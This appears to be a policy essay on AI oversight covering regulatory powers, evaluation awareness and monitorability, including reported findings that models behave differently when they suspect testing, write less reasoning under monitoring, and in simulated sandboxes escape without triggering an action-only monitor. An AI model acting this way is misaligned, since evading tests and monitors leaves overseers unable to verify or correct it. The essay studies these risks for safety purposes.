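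The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, including ordering a company to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. The US government had to rely on an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. Companies can also restrain themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing one stage of training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, but they did so after the harm and can return to full speed whenever they like.

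### Models that know they are being tested

The biggest obstacle to copying the navy's war games at Newport may be that AI models, unlike miniature ships, increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, collects the institute's findings from pre-release tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present.

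In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of test awareness had risen from 1–2% in one model to 20.6% in later experimental ones. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. This is a strong reason to worry that good test results overstate how well models behave outside tests.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run and n runs go by without a problem. The highest p that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is given by

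(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 test runs without misbehavior, testers can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But suppose, as an extreme case, that the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other 40 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its misbehavior rate in that situation is about 7%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless.

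Nobody outside the companies knows how much smaller. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audits found test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company didn't estimate how much that awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. In principle, it could measure this by suppressing the awareness inside the model and running the test again.

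Monitoring a model while it works is an alternative to testing it beforehand, but monitoring is getting harder too. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed complicated steps.

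### Foresight that turns out wrong

The institute's December results are also one of the best examples of anticipation in AI. In May it published a forecast, based partly on 25 expert interviews, of how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. It then measured the things it had predicted would weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many are weakening, some faster than expected. Because the institute went back to check, it learned within seven months that its forecast was right about the direction and partly wrong about the speed.

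Other well-informed people have also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace for the year. Forecasts can also err the other way, and the interwar belief that bombers would always get through shows how much harm a confident mistake can do.

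An institution can act sensibly without being sure, because the choice depends on the cost of acting as well as on the odds. It should act on a warning when

(chance that the warning is right) × (harm that acting would prevent) > (cost of acting)

If pausing a set of tests costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, the pause is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. At that threshold, about 99 out of 100 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. Few officials could defend that record to a legislature, or to a company whose launch was delayed each time. An agency that wants its staff to act early therefore has to record the odds before the outcome is known, and judge staff on whether those odds justified the decision.
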